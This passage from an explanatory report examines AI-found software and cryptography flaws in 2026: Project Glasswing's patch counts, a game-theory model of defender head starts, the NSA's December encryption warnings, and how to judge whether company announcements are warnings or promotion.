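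VulnCheck's research suggests that the ledger's count is too low. Garrity searched public records for flaws credited to Anthropic and found 442 with a CVE, an identifier in the main public catalogue of security flaws. That is twice the number of fixes in the ledger, but only about 0.5% of the 93,450 flaws added to the catalogue in 2026 by then.

Comparing fixes with all 37,966 flagged flaws is also unfair to the maintainers, who had received only 5,087 reports. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's and concluded that the criticism is partly right but also partly misreads the numbers. The fair criticism is that Anthropic found flaws several times faster than it could check and report them.

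Cornelißen also points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. When Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product, it can fix the flaw in the next update without telling anyone how it was found, and the fix never appears in Anthropic's tally. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, almost three times the 97 open-source patches in Anthropic's count at the time. A release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

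The open-source figures probably understate how much repair the project led to, perhaps by a lot. The size of the gap is unknown because nobody has published how many of the 10,000 serious flaws that partners found were fixed. Partners with good results may also have been more likely to talk about them.

It is even harder to tell how many of the repairs the announcement caused. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers released patches at record rates over the summer, and the Linux project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in October. Anthropic says that Glasswing prompted many other organisations to check their code with models already on sale. Some surely did so because of the news, but others would have done it anyway, since those models were also getting better at finding flaws.

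VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws, one of them in Ghost, a program for publishing websites. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws are not very useful to attackers. It could equally mean that people repaired the dangerous ones in time, which is what the project was for. (The two-in-442 figure would look the same either way.)

### How much does a head start help?

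*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents the choice Anthropic faced as a mathematical game between an AI company, a defender and an attacker. The company moves first. It can release a new AI model to both sides at once, give it to the defender alone for a set number of weeks before releasing it to everyone, or withhold it from both.

The defender and the attacker then take one step each per week for 48 weeks. To protect a program, the defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users install the patch gradually, so full protection takes about nine more weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), and can then attack every week. The attacker can also study a released patch to learn what it fixes. Attacks do less damage as more users install the patch.

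Each step has a certain chance of succeeding in a given week, and a better AI model raises that chance. If a step succeeds with probability *p* each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimated these chances for five AI models, including Mythos Preview and the best earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6:

| Chance of success per week | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
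| Find the flaw (either side) | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test the patch | 29% | 37% |

Adding up the average waits shows why a head start matters. For a single flaw, leaving aside attackers who study the patch and allowing one week for shipping, they come to:

| Policy | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
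| Nobody gets Mythos | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both sides get it | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender gets it | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Releasing Mythos to everyone speeds up both sides but helps the attacker more, so the time between exploit and patch grows from a week and a half to about three weeks. If only the defender has it, the patch comes out before the exploit. The same pattern holds in the full model, which includes attackers who study patches. The outcome depends mainly on the gap between the two sides' AI. When both sides use the same AI, moving from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview makes attacks more frequent and leaves the defender hardly better off.

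Each week of delay also hurts the company, so it doesn't hold the model back forever. For Mythos, the best head start was 24 weeks with two flaws to repair and 12 weeks with one. Compared with immediate release, the 24-week head start cut the share of weeks with an attack from 34% to 27%, and prevented roughly as much damage as three and a half weeks of attacks on a completely unprotected program. Real maintainers were dealing with more than either case assumes, since Anthropic had sent an average of seven or eight reports to each project by November.

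Landolt and colleagues report that giving defenders a head start was the best policy in 80% to 95% of cases. They were unsure of the success rates in their model, so for each of four moves from one AI model to the next, they drew 150 random sets of plausible rates and worked out the company's best policy under each set. A head start was best in 80% of the sets for the move from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and in 95% for the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. These percentages don't measure the chance that a head start works or the share of attacks it prevents. Attacks fell by an average of 14% to 41%, depending on the move.

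The percentage shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on getting the success rates exactly right. It doesn't test the model's structure, which is the same in every draw. Five copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, playing different security experts, guessed the rates from test results.

The assumption that matters most for Glasswing is that a better AI model makes patching faster. Landolt and colleagues found that the defender's results depended more on the speed of writing and testing patches than on anything else. In practice those were the steps where overworked maintainers got stuck. Suppose Mythos helps the defender find flaws but leaves patching as slow as it was with Opus 4.6. The patch then ships after 11.8 weeks on average, just behind the attacker's 11.7, and almost all of the advantage from giving the defender early access has gone. (Keeping the model from the attacker would still be worthwhile.)

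The model also has a single defender who gets the AI immediately, whereas Anthropic started with about 50 organisations and thousands of others had to wait. In the model, the attacker has only the older AI for the whole head start, which requires that nobody steals the new one and no rival releases anything as good. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between AI companies for later research. Holding Mythos back for 24 weeks from 7 April would have delayed its release until 22 September. By then, OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.6 for more than two months, after first restricting it to trusted partners.

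Other assumptions have the opposite effect. The attacker in the model cares only about doing damage, not about cost, so real attacks might be fewer. Overall, the paper gives a good reason to let defenders use a dangerous AI model before attackers can, and a rough idea of how long they might need. It is less informative about announcements, because its defender starts work as soon as the AI model arrives, whereas a real one has to hear the news, believe it and find someone to do the work.

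### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers were slower to use AI than many officials had feared. On 22 September Martin reported that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of patches. On 24 November the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The attackers used AI agents to run software that security professionals had built to test their own defences. The agents ran on cheap open models or illegally resold access. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. They were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for anyone looking.

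The autumn rise in attacks doesn't show that Glasswing failed, because the attacks mostly didn't involve the kind of problem it set out to fix. Anthropic's partners were looking for unknown flaws in important software. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in the new attacks were novel, and gave examples such as a forgotten digital key or a connection that someone had left unprotected. Patching every flaw in Linux wouldn't protect a company that has left a password exposed.

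No one knows how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had said nothing. The warning may have led thousands of organisations to secure their systems, and the rise might otherwise have been twice as large, or criminals may mainly have learned from it that AI had become good at hacking, which would have made things worse. The NCSC's description, as Martin reports it, doesn't include a count. Some of the rise may also come from better detection, since people who have just read about AI attacks are more likely to recognise and report one.

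The NCSC thought that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The Five Eyes had issued their alert in June, at least two months before the rise began, and the basic advice was much older. Many organisations had therefore not taken basic precautions despite repeated public warnings. Organisations that did act are less likely to have been victims, so the attacks can't show what share of all organisations ignored the warnings.

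A better test would compare organisations that got early help with similar ones that didn't. Anthropic admitted its partners in two waves, about 50 in April and about 150 in June, but comparing the two wouldn't be fair because it chose the first group for having the most important software, which also attracts attackers. If it had filled some of the early places at random from equally important applicants, it could have measured how much the two-month head start helped by counting attacks and unpatched flaws among those chosen and those who had to wait.

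## Can a warning work when the details must stay secret?

A warning can work without details if people should respond the same way whatever they are. US officials and AI companies relied on this in December 2026, when they announced that AI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They would not say which cryptography was affected or how the weaknesses worked. Several large companies brought forward their security plans within days, but many people couldn't tell what had happened or how worried to be.

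A warning with too little detail gives people no strong reason to believe it and may leave them unsure what to do. But too much detail helps attackers, who may use the information faster than a hospital or a bank can.

### Why mathematics has no quick patch

For ordinary software flaws, coordinated vulnerability disclosure mostly avoids the dilemma by keeping the details secret only until a repair exists. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser typically takes four steps:

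1. Report the flaw privately to the browser's maker.
2. Set a deadline, often 90 days, for the maker to release a patch.
3. Give users a few weeks to install the patch.
4. Publish the details.

A publication deadline stops a software maker from ignoring a report of a flaw. Publication lets other programmers learn from the mistake and lets outsiders check that the flaw was real. Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed a similar pattern.

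Sometimes a researcher has to warn people before most users are safe. In July 2008 Dan Kaminsky announced a flaw in the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find each other. Software makers released patches the same day. Kaminsky withheld the details for a month so that network operators could install them, and asked other specialists not to guess in public. One of them published a largely correct guess after 13 days, and attack code followed within the week. Operators still had almost two weeks to install the patches before the guess appeared.

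A weakness in mathematics is harder to fix. Public-key cryptography, which lets two computers set up a private connection without sharing a secret key beforehand, relies on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to undo. If someone finds a much quicker way to undo one of them, every program that relies on it becomes weaker at once. No company can patch the mathematics, so people have to replace the method in browsers, bank servers, phones and satellites, and both ends of a connection must support the new method before they can use it.

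Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the NSA, the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's secrets, has estimated that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems. Some equipment can't switch to new cryptography at all. Many devices check a digital signature, which shows who produced a file, before they install an update, and manufacturers may build the checking method permanently into the hardware. If attackers learned to forge those signatures, the owner might have to buy a new device.

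Eavesdroppers can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Patching a browser protects it from future attacks on the flaw, but a bank that replaces its encryption in 2027 cannot protect messages intercepted in 2026. Delaying the warning until everyone had replaced their encryption could take a decade, and people would meanwhile keep sending messages that others could one day read.

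### Which details help whom?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "information hazard", pointed out that information can be dangerous without being detailed. A bare idea may be enough, such as the knowledge that an attack is possible. Drawing attention to something can also be dangerous, even if anyone could have found it. A warning about cryptography could include any of the following:

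| Detail | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists | A reason to replace old cryptography sooner | A reason to look for it |
| What to use instead | Enough to start work | Very little |
| Which algorithm is weak | Shows which systems to replace first | Narrows the search a great deal |
| How much computing an attack needs | Shows how urgent the work is | Shows whether an attack is worth attempting |
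| The method of attack | Lets experts check the claim | Nearly everything |

A warning that gives the remedy but withholds the attack method can help administrators without being very dangerous, because attackers need the method most. The hardest choice is whether to name the algorithm, since that helps both administrators and attackers.

AI makes that choice harder. An attacker with a strong enough model may only need to know which problem to give it, without being a great mathematician. Secrecy then lasts until somebody else's model finds the same weakness. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an anonymous source who mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. It quotes no official figure for the gap.

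### Six days of announcements

In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI system could break commonly used encryption. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) describes days of speculation about methods such as RSA, which helps protect web traffic and online banking.

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published research that seemed to explain the rumours. Its unreleased models had found a new way to attack lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some of the new post-quantum standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, use this kind of cryptography. But the attack was only theoretical. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a newly formed panel of independent cryptographers found that the attack would need far more computing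 power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

Anthropic had shown the work to the panel and the US government before publishing it. The company said the result had no practical consequences for today's security but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the announcement caused a backlash among security specialists, who pointed out that RSA was unaffected and useful quantum computers were still years away.

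On Wednesday 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. It also joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office in issuing a statement to a wider audience. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice that day. Matishak and Martin noted that it was unclear whether the agencies were talking about Anthropic's lattice research or something else.

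NIST (2026), the US institute that sets civilian cryptography standards, published a short statement late on Thursday. The *Financial Times* reported the same day that Anthropic and OpenAI had made the discoveries. The two companies confirmed this on Saturday in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) and said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

| Date | Who | What they disclosed | What they withheld |
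|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | A theoretical attack on lattice cryptography | The models that found it |
| 2 December | NSA | AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography in use, and what organisations should do | The companies, the algorithms and the nature of the discoveries |
| 2 December | NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | The discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat | The companies, the algorithms and the nature of the discoveries |
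| 2 December | Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle | They supported moving to the new standards as soon as possible | Which of them had made the discoveries |
| 3 December | NIST | It still trusted the new standards and would bring forward the retirement of the old ones | The algorithms, and any assessment of the unpublished findings |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, the new standards were unaffected, and both companies would switch to them by mid-2027 | The algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery |

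Outsiders had some confirmation that the discoveries were real. The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

### A significant threat, but not an immediate one

On 2 December the NSA told owners of national security systems that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the joint statement that day, the NSA and the other agencies told everyone else that AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Many people read both and wondered which to believe.

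They can both be true. The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test for people worried about quantum computers, and it works equally well here. You are safe only if

**time the data must stay secret + time to replace the cryptography ≤ time until someone can break it**

Suppose someone will be able to break an encryption method ten years from now. A theatre that uses it needs two years to replace it, and must keep customers' card numbers secret for about four years, until the cards expire. That makes six years, which leaves four to spare. A clinic needs three years to replace the method and must keep medical records private for 20. That makes 23 years, and it has only ten. Anyone who records the clinic's messages while it is replacing its encryption will be able to read them at least ten years too soon.

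Many military secrets, like the clinic's records, must stay secret for years, so the NSA has good reason to rush even if nobody can break the encryption today. Each month saved protects another month of messages. There is usually more time to replace digital signatures, because an attacker who learns to forge them in ten years can't go back and install a malicious update today.

The agencies could have explained this in a paragraph. Instead, people had to interpret an ambiguous phrase. A threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few targets, or widespread in five years. On Saturday the two companies said more clearly that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

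### How people reacted

The lattice papers made the warning harder to understand. On Monday, Anthropic reported a reason to be slightly less confident in the mathematics behind some of the new standards. On Wednesday, the government told organisations to adopt those standards quickly. An administrator might reasonably have wondered whether the replacement was any safer. A day later, NIST said it had assessed Anthropic's research and still trusted the standards.

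Well-informed people also gave advice that was hard to reconcile. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal". *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that he told people to assume anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main method on the web, could be at risk. But NSA guidance suggested a larger version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that couldn't yet switch. Prince also wrote that "we're not doomed" and that there was still time. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and called it a strategic priority, not an emergency.

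Some headlines went further than the officials had. Futurism's headline on Tangermann's article said that AI companies had "broken" major encryption protocols, which the NSA had not said. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported the same day that experts saw no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

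Specialists also started guessing. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, tried to infer what had been discovered by looking at which algorithms the NSA had flagged in its guidance. The security writer Bruce Schneier passed on what a source had told him. Their guesses may be wrong, but they illustrate a problem Kaminsky also faced, which is that practical advice can give clues about the secret to both experts and attackers. The agencies could have hidden the clues only by making their advice vaguer.

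Financial markets also reacted quickly. Reuters reported that Wednesday's announcement had triggered a "dramatic decline" in bitcoin, which depends on cryptography to establish ownership. The NSA had told operators of government systems to remove several unapproved methods, including some used in cryptocurrencies, though it didn't say that anyone had weakened them. Rumours had unsettled markets before Wednesday, so it is hard to say how much of bitcoin's fall the announcement caused. Shares in Cloudflare rose by more than 10%, and shares in Anthropic by more than 5% in early trading on Thursday.

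The fall in bitcoin's price suggests that some investors took the danger seriously, but selling a bitcoin only passes the risk to the buyer. To reduce the risk, bitcoin's users would have to agree on new software and move their coins to addresses that it protects.

### Soghoian's criticism

The most detailed criticism came from Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, who argued in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the people best placed to explain the danger had said almost nothing. NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, issued a statement late in the day that named no algorithms and was not linked from its home page. Academic cryptographers who knew the details had, as Soghoian understood it, promised to keep them secret, and they risked losing access to the biggest event in their field if they spoke. The public therefore had to rely on hints and on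 the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

Outsiders distrust the NSA because it breaks codes as well as protecting them, so they can't easily tell whether it wants secrecy for the public's sake or its own. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses had always existed, and Soghoian asked whether the NSA had already known about them, which only people with access to classified information could answer. But the NSA's public advice gives some grounds for trust, because foreign governments can follow it too. If the agency had been using the weaknesses to read their messages, it would have had a reason to keep quiet.

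Soghoian also worried that panic would lead to rushed upgrades. Before the year 2000, organisations spent years planning and testing repairs to computers that might mishandle the new date. A hurried change of cryptography would cost more than a planned one and could shut down important systems. This is a good reason to give people a realistic timetable, but not to say nothing, since organisations that heard later would have to rush even more.

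Soghoian proposed briefing more cryptographers, allowing them to talk, and making NIST the government's main voice on the subject. The cryptographers could have told the public how urgent the problem was without describing an attack. But each extra person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely, and an expert allowed to discuss only part of it can reveal more than intended.

### Why the details stayed secret

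Anthropic and OpenAI said they had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They said they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release partly because "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". Publishing the methods would have left defenders much less time. The agencies expected criminals and hostile states to have similar AI eventually, and wanted companies to strengthen their systems before then.

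The reason for withholding the dates is less obvious. A date might help a rival estimate how capable a model must be to find the weaknesses. But without one, outsiders can't check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", or work out how long the public waited to hear about them. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had held back its AI cryptography work since October at the NSA's request. If that request followed the discovery, the public heard at least a month after the government did.

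According to the Reuters sources, OpenAI and Google had also paused such research for the NSA. The agency was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, give it a first look at important findings, and limit what ordinary customers could do with commercial models. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that on 8 December the NSA pushed back on reports that it had asked companies to pause.

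Altman said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this case, because encryption is so important to security. Soghoian expected the limits to fail, since foreign companies could do the same research and "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The two AI companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who similarly argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the discoveries.

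Restricting who can read a finished attack is easier to defend than stopping the research. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed. The world is moving to new cryptographic standards, and a pause would keep researchers from using some of the strongest AI models to test them before billions of devices depend on them. One source told Reuters that the proposed rules could also prevent some foreign cryptographers from reading their own work.

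### What people could do with the warning

The NSA's advice was practical, considering how much it left out. The agency told organisations to list where they use vulnerable cryptography, assess the risks, and start with the most important systems. It also told them to check, when buying equipment, that it supports the new standards and has enough memory and processing power for later changes. A hospital can follow this advice without knowing which algorithm is weak, because it already had to replace the old public-key methods.

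That was partly luck, because governments had already spent years preparing for quantum computers, and NIST had published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2020, officials could have warned people but not told them what to install. That could still happen if AI finds a serious weakness in the new standards, which is why the NSA also recommends "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding the system.

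Anthropic and OpenAI made their warning more believable by acting on it. They moved their deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027, less than seven months after the statement, and promised to finish critical systems sooner. Reuters reported that Google and Mozilla also sped up their plans. Some of these companies knew more than the public did, so their response doesn't show that the public warning was enough by itself. But their response may help people who never heard the warning, because browsers and online services can adopt new encryption through routine updates.

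Organisations that run their own equipment had a harder decision. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out the plan in force before December, under which NIST would disallow the old public-key methods after 2035. Federal agencies had earlier deadlines for their most important systems, with 2030 for setting up encrypted connections and 2031 for digital signatures. On 3 December NIST promised a faster timetable but gave no dates. A hospital administrator who believed the warning could start listing affected equipment that afternoon, but still didn't know whether to aim for 2027 or 2030.

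## How can outsiders tell a warning from promotion?

American and British agencies vouched for the cryptography findings that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. More often, the only source for a claim about an unreleased model is the company that built it, which gains if people think the model is powerful. Although outsiders can't observe the company's motives, they can ask whether it would have said the same thing if the claim were exaggerated, and they can sometimes check the claim itself.

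### Why one announcement can be both

If a company says its model can break into web browsers, it warns everyone who uses a browser. It also tells security departments what they might want to buy. Ambitious researchers learn where the strongest models are, and officials learn whom to consult when they write rules.

Investors may like what worries safety researchers. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the company's core business plan. Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it did this. The same prospect is the usual reason people fear losing control of AI.

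*Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that readers should treat model releases and their documentation as advertising, though it adds that this doesn't make everything in them false. That seems right. A company with a real breakthrough has as much reason to advertise as one with a mediocre product, so a commercial motive makes an announcement less informative without making it untrue.

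A company's warning that its model is dangerous is weaker evidence if the company would also say this about a harmless model to attract customers. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that the company would warn about a dangerous model 90% of the time. If it would also warn about a harmless model 60% of the time, hearing the warning should raise your estimate only to 39%. If it would warn about a harmless model only 10% of the time, the warning should raise your estimate to 79%.

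### When companies announce early

Marketing researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. The computer industry calls products "vaporware" when companies announce them but deliver them very late or never. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao asked whether companies do this on purpose, to discourage rivals from developing similar products. They compared a model of this strategy with real software announcements and concluded that some companies did use it.

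An early announcement can also make customers wait. In *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War* (2003), David Dranove and Neil Gandal found that news of the coming DIVX format, a rival to the DVD, temporarily slowed sales of DVD players, although DIVX failed soon after its launch.

Announcing a product early can hurt a company that already has something to sell, because customers may wait for the new version. Jehoshua Eliashberg and Thomas Robertson (1988) found in *New Product Preannouncing Behavior* that small companies and those with little market power were more likely to announce early. According to ITPro's *What is vaporware?*, Adam Osborne's boasts about unfinished computers supposedly ended demand for the one his company was selling and bankrupted the company, though later analysis also blamed competitors. AI companies run less of this risk, since a chatbot subscriber has no reason to cancel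 when a better model is coming to the same subscription.

Companies that announce a date often miss it. *The Dynamics of Crowdfunding* (Mollick, 2014) followed design and technology projects that had raised money from the public on Kickstarter. Most of the founders seemed to keep their promises, but more than 75% delivered late. These were mostly small teams making their first product, so the figure is a poor estimate for OpenAI or Google. Still, the results suggest that people who announce a product early are more likely to deliver it late than to have made it up.

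Vague product announcements seem to impress investors less than specific ones. Alina Sorescu, Venkatesh Shankar and Tarun Kushwaha (2007) found in *New Product Preannouncements and Shareholder Value* that a company's share price rose in the short run only if the company gave specific information about the product.

A warning about AI often concerns a model that already exists, so the company is unlikely to be promoting vaporware. It is more likely to exaggerate what the model can do or to show only its best results.

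### The criticism of the Mythos claims

Critics accused Anthropic of presenting promotion as a warning in April 2026, when it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, pointed out that Anthropic gave no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing automated security tools, according to AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*. A large number of findings means little without that rate, because a program that flagged every line of code would catch every flaw but also raise many false alarms.

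Khlaaf also argued that by withholding the model, even from independent evaluators, Anthropic could present itself as responsible while stopping experts from checking its claims. Bruce Schneier objected that the public had to take the claims on trust. Ajder, another expert in the same article, thought the claims looked substantial.

Others looked for the evidence behind the claim of "thousands" of unknown flaws. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile post on the blog flyingpenguin, noted that the count appeared only in the launch announcements and not in the 244-page system card. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that the claim rested on 198 manual reviews, and that many of the flaws were in older software or were impossible to exploit.

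A sample of 198 findings can be large enough, but how reviewers chose them matters more than the number. If they had picked 198 at random and confirmed 90% of them, the true rate would probably be within about four percentage points of 90%.

Anthropic's update in May answered the complaint about false positives fairly well. Outside security firms had rejected about 9% of the supposedly serious flaws they checked. But the model's assessment was wrong for 38% of them, counting the real bugs it had rated too severely.

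Evidence from third parties partly addressed the complaint about trust. Software maintainers published patches, which anyone can read, for flaws the model had found, and Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model. Those tests weren't the open evaluation Khlaaf wanted, but the institute is a government agency with no product to sell.

There is still little evidence comparing Mythos with existing tools. AI Productivity describes an early test on curl, the data-transfer program, in which Mythos flagged five problems, only one of them real and that one low in severity. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, concluded that the model had done about as well as earlier tools on code already cleared of most accessible flaws. The 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox look much more impressive, but the first announcements left out how many were already known and how many an attacker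 could use. A fair test would run Mythos and the older tools on the same programs with the same budget and count the confirmed flaws each found.

Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* suggested that Mythos might be mostly the previous model tuned for a few benchmarks, and argued that we should almost entirely discount what AI companies claim about themselves. The first suggestion now looks wrong, given what Mozilla and others found. The second goes too far, because some of Anthropic's claims were much easier to check than others. Anyone could confirm that OpenBSD had patched a 27-year-old flaw, but very few people could verify the claim of "thousands" of flaws.

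### What false alarms do to later warnings

Each exaggerated warning may make people less willing to believe the next one. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with tornado warnings, since about three in four in the United States are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, similar tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The paper concluded that forecasters couldn't reduce casualties by warning more readily, because the extra false alarms would do about as much harm as the extra correct warnings would prevent.

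But the effect is harder to find when researchers ask people directly. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states for *Cry Wolf Effect?* People's estimates of how often warnings were false didn't correlate with the actual rate in their county, and the actual rate didn't predict whether they said they took shelter. The two studies measured different things. People may misreport what they do in a storm, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that Simmons and Sutter couldn't adjust for.

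A laboratory experiment suggests that warnings are more useful when they include probabilities. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice was a false alarm. Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were either very common or very rare, and slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing helped more, because they became more likely to follow the advice and made better decisions.

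AI companies could also include probabilities and dates in their warnings. "We think there is a 60% chance that attackers will have a model like this by October" is more useful to a hospital than "attackers may soon have such models", and it does less damage to the company's reputation if attackers don't have one by then.

The comparison between tornado warnings and AI warnings is uncertain for two reasons. People learn within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, but they still disagree about whether OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was a false alarm. Unlike the National Weather Service, AI companies also sell what they warn about. People may forgive the Weather Service's mistakes as honest ones but be less generous to a company whose mistaken warning was good for business.

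### Tests for a claim

Outsiders can learn a lot from whether a claim is specific, gives a date, can be checked and would hurt the company if false. The possible harm matters because a company that risks nothing by exaggerating will probably exaggerate sooner or later.

| Claim | Specific? | Dated? | Checkable? | Costly if false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD | Yes | Yes, it had already happened | Yes, from the patch | Yes, the maintainers could have denied it |
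| Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws | Partly, since the model judged what was serious | Yes, it had already happened | Hardly at all in April, partly from May | Somewhat, once Anthropic had promised a report |
| OpenAI will have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 | No | Yes | No, OpenAI published no test | Only a little |

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced its goal of building an automated research intern. The same day, it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money. Sam Altman said that the company might completely fail to meet the goal but that the public should know its plans. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the goal.

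Human interns vary, and OpenAI hadn't said in advance which tasks an automated intern should be able to do or how reliably, so it is hard to say whether it succeeded. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published that November, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents did well at monitoring training runs (79%) and badly at writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

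OpenAI could have made the goal checkable by naming a set of tasks, a pass mark and an outside judge. For example, it could have predicted that its system would complete half of 200 unpublished tasks chosen by METR. Even the vague version gave people 11 months' notice that the company expected AI to take over some of its research. Judging by the November figures, OpenAI seems to have been broadly right about the direction.

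### Proving it later with a hash

Sometimes a company can't give details without helping attackers, as with an unpatched flaw. It can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the details, which lets it prove later what it knew without revealing anything now. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can practically recover the file from the string or find a second file that gives the same string.

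1. The company writes down its finding in full, with any proof or attack code.
2. It adds a long random number to the file. Otherwise someone who suspected what the file said could hash a list of guesses and look for a match.
3. It computes the hash and publishes it where it can't later change it, such as in a newspaper or an archive that other people run.
4. After the danger has passed, it publishes the file, including the random number.
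5. Anyone can compute the hash of the file. If it matches the published one, the company must have had that exact text by the earlier date.

The practice of committing to a claim before revealing it is older than computers. In 1676 the physicist Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, and gave the solution two years later. In April 2026 Anthropic did the same with hashes, for flaws that Mythos Preview had found but that maintainers hadn't yet patched.

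A hash proves that a company had a text, but not that the text is true. A dishonest company could hash ten contradictory predictions, later reveal only the correct one, and appear to have foreseen the outcome. To prevent this, a company can number its hashes and promise to reveal the text behind every one by a set date.

Hashes could also show whether a company had reported a danger promptly. If a company published a hash of its security findings every Friday, whether or not it had found anything important, nobody could learn from the hash that something had happened. But a year later, outsiders could see in which week the company had first recorded a weakness and how long it had waited to warn people. (A cautious company would use two unrelated hash functions, since the public doesn't know which algorithms the December findings affect.)

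### Two disclosures about the pace of AI research

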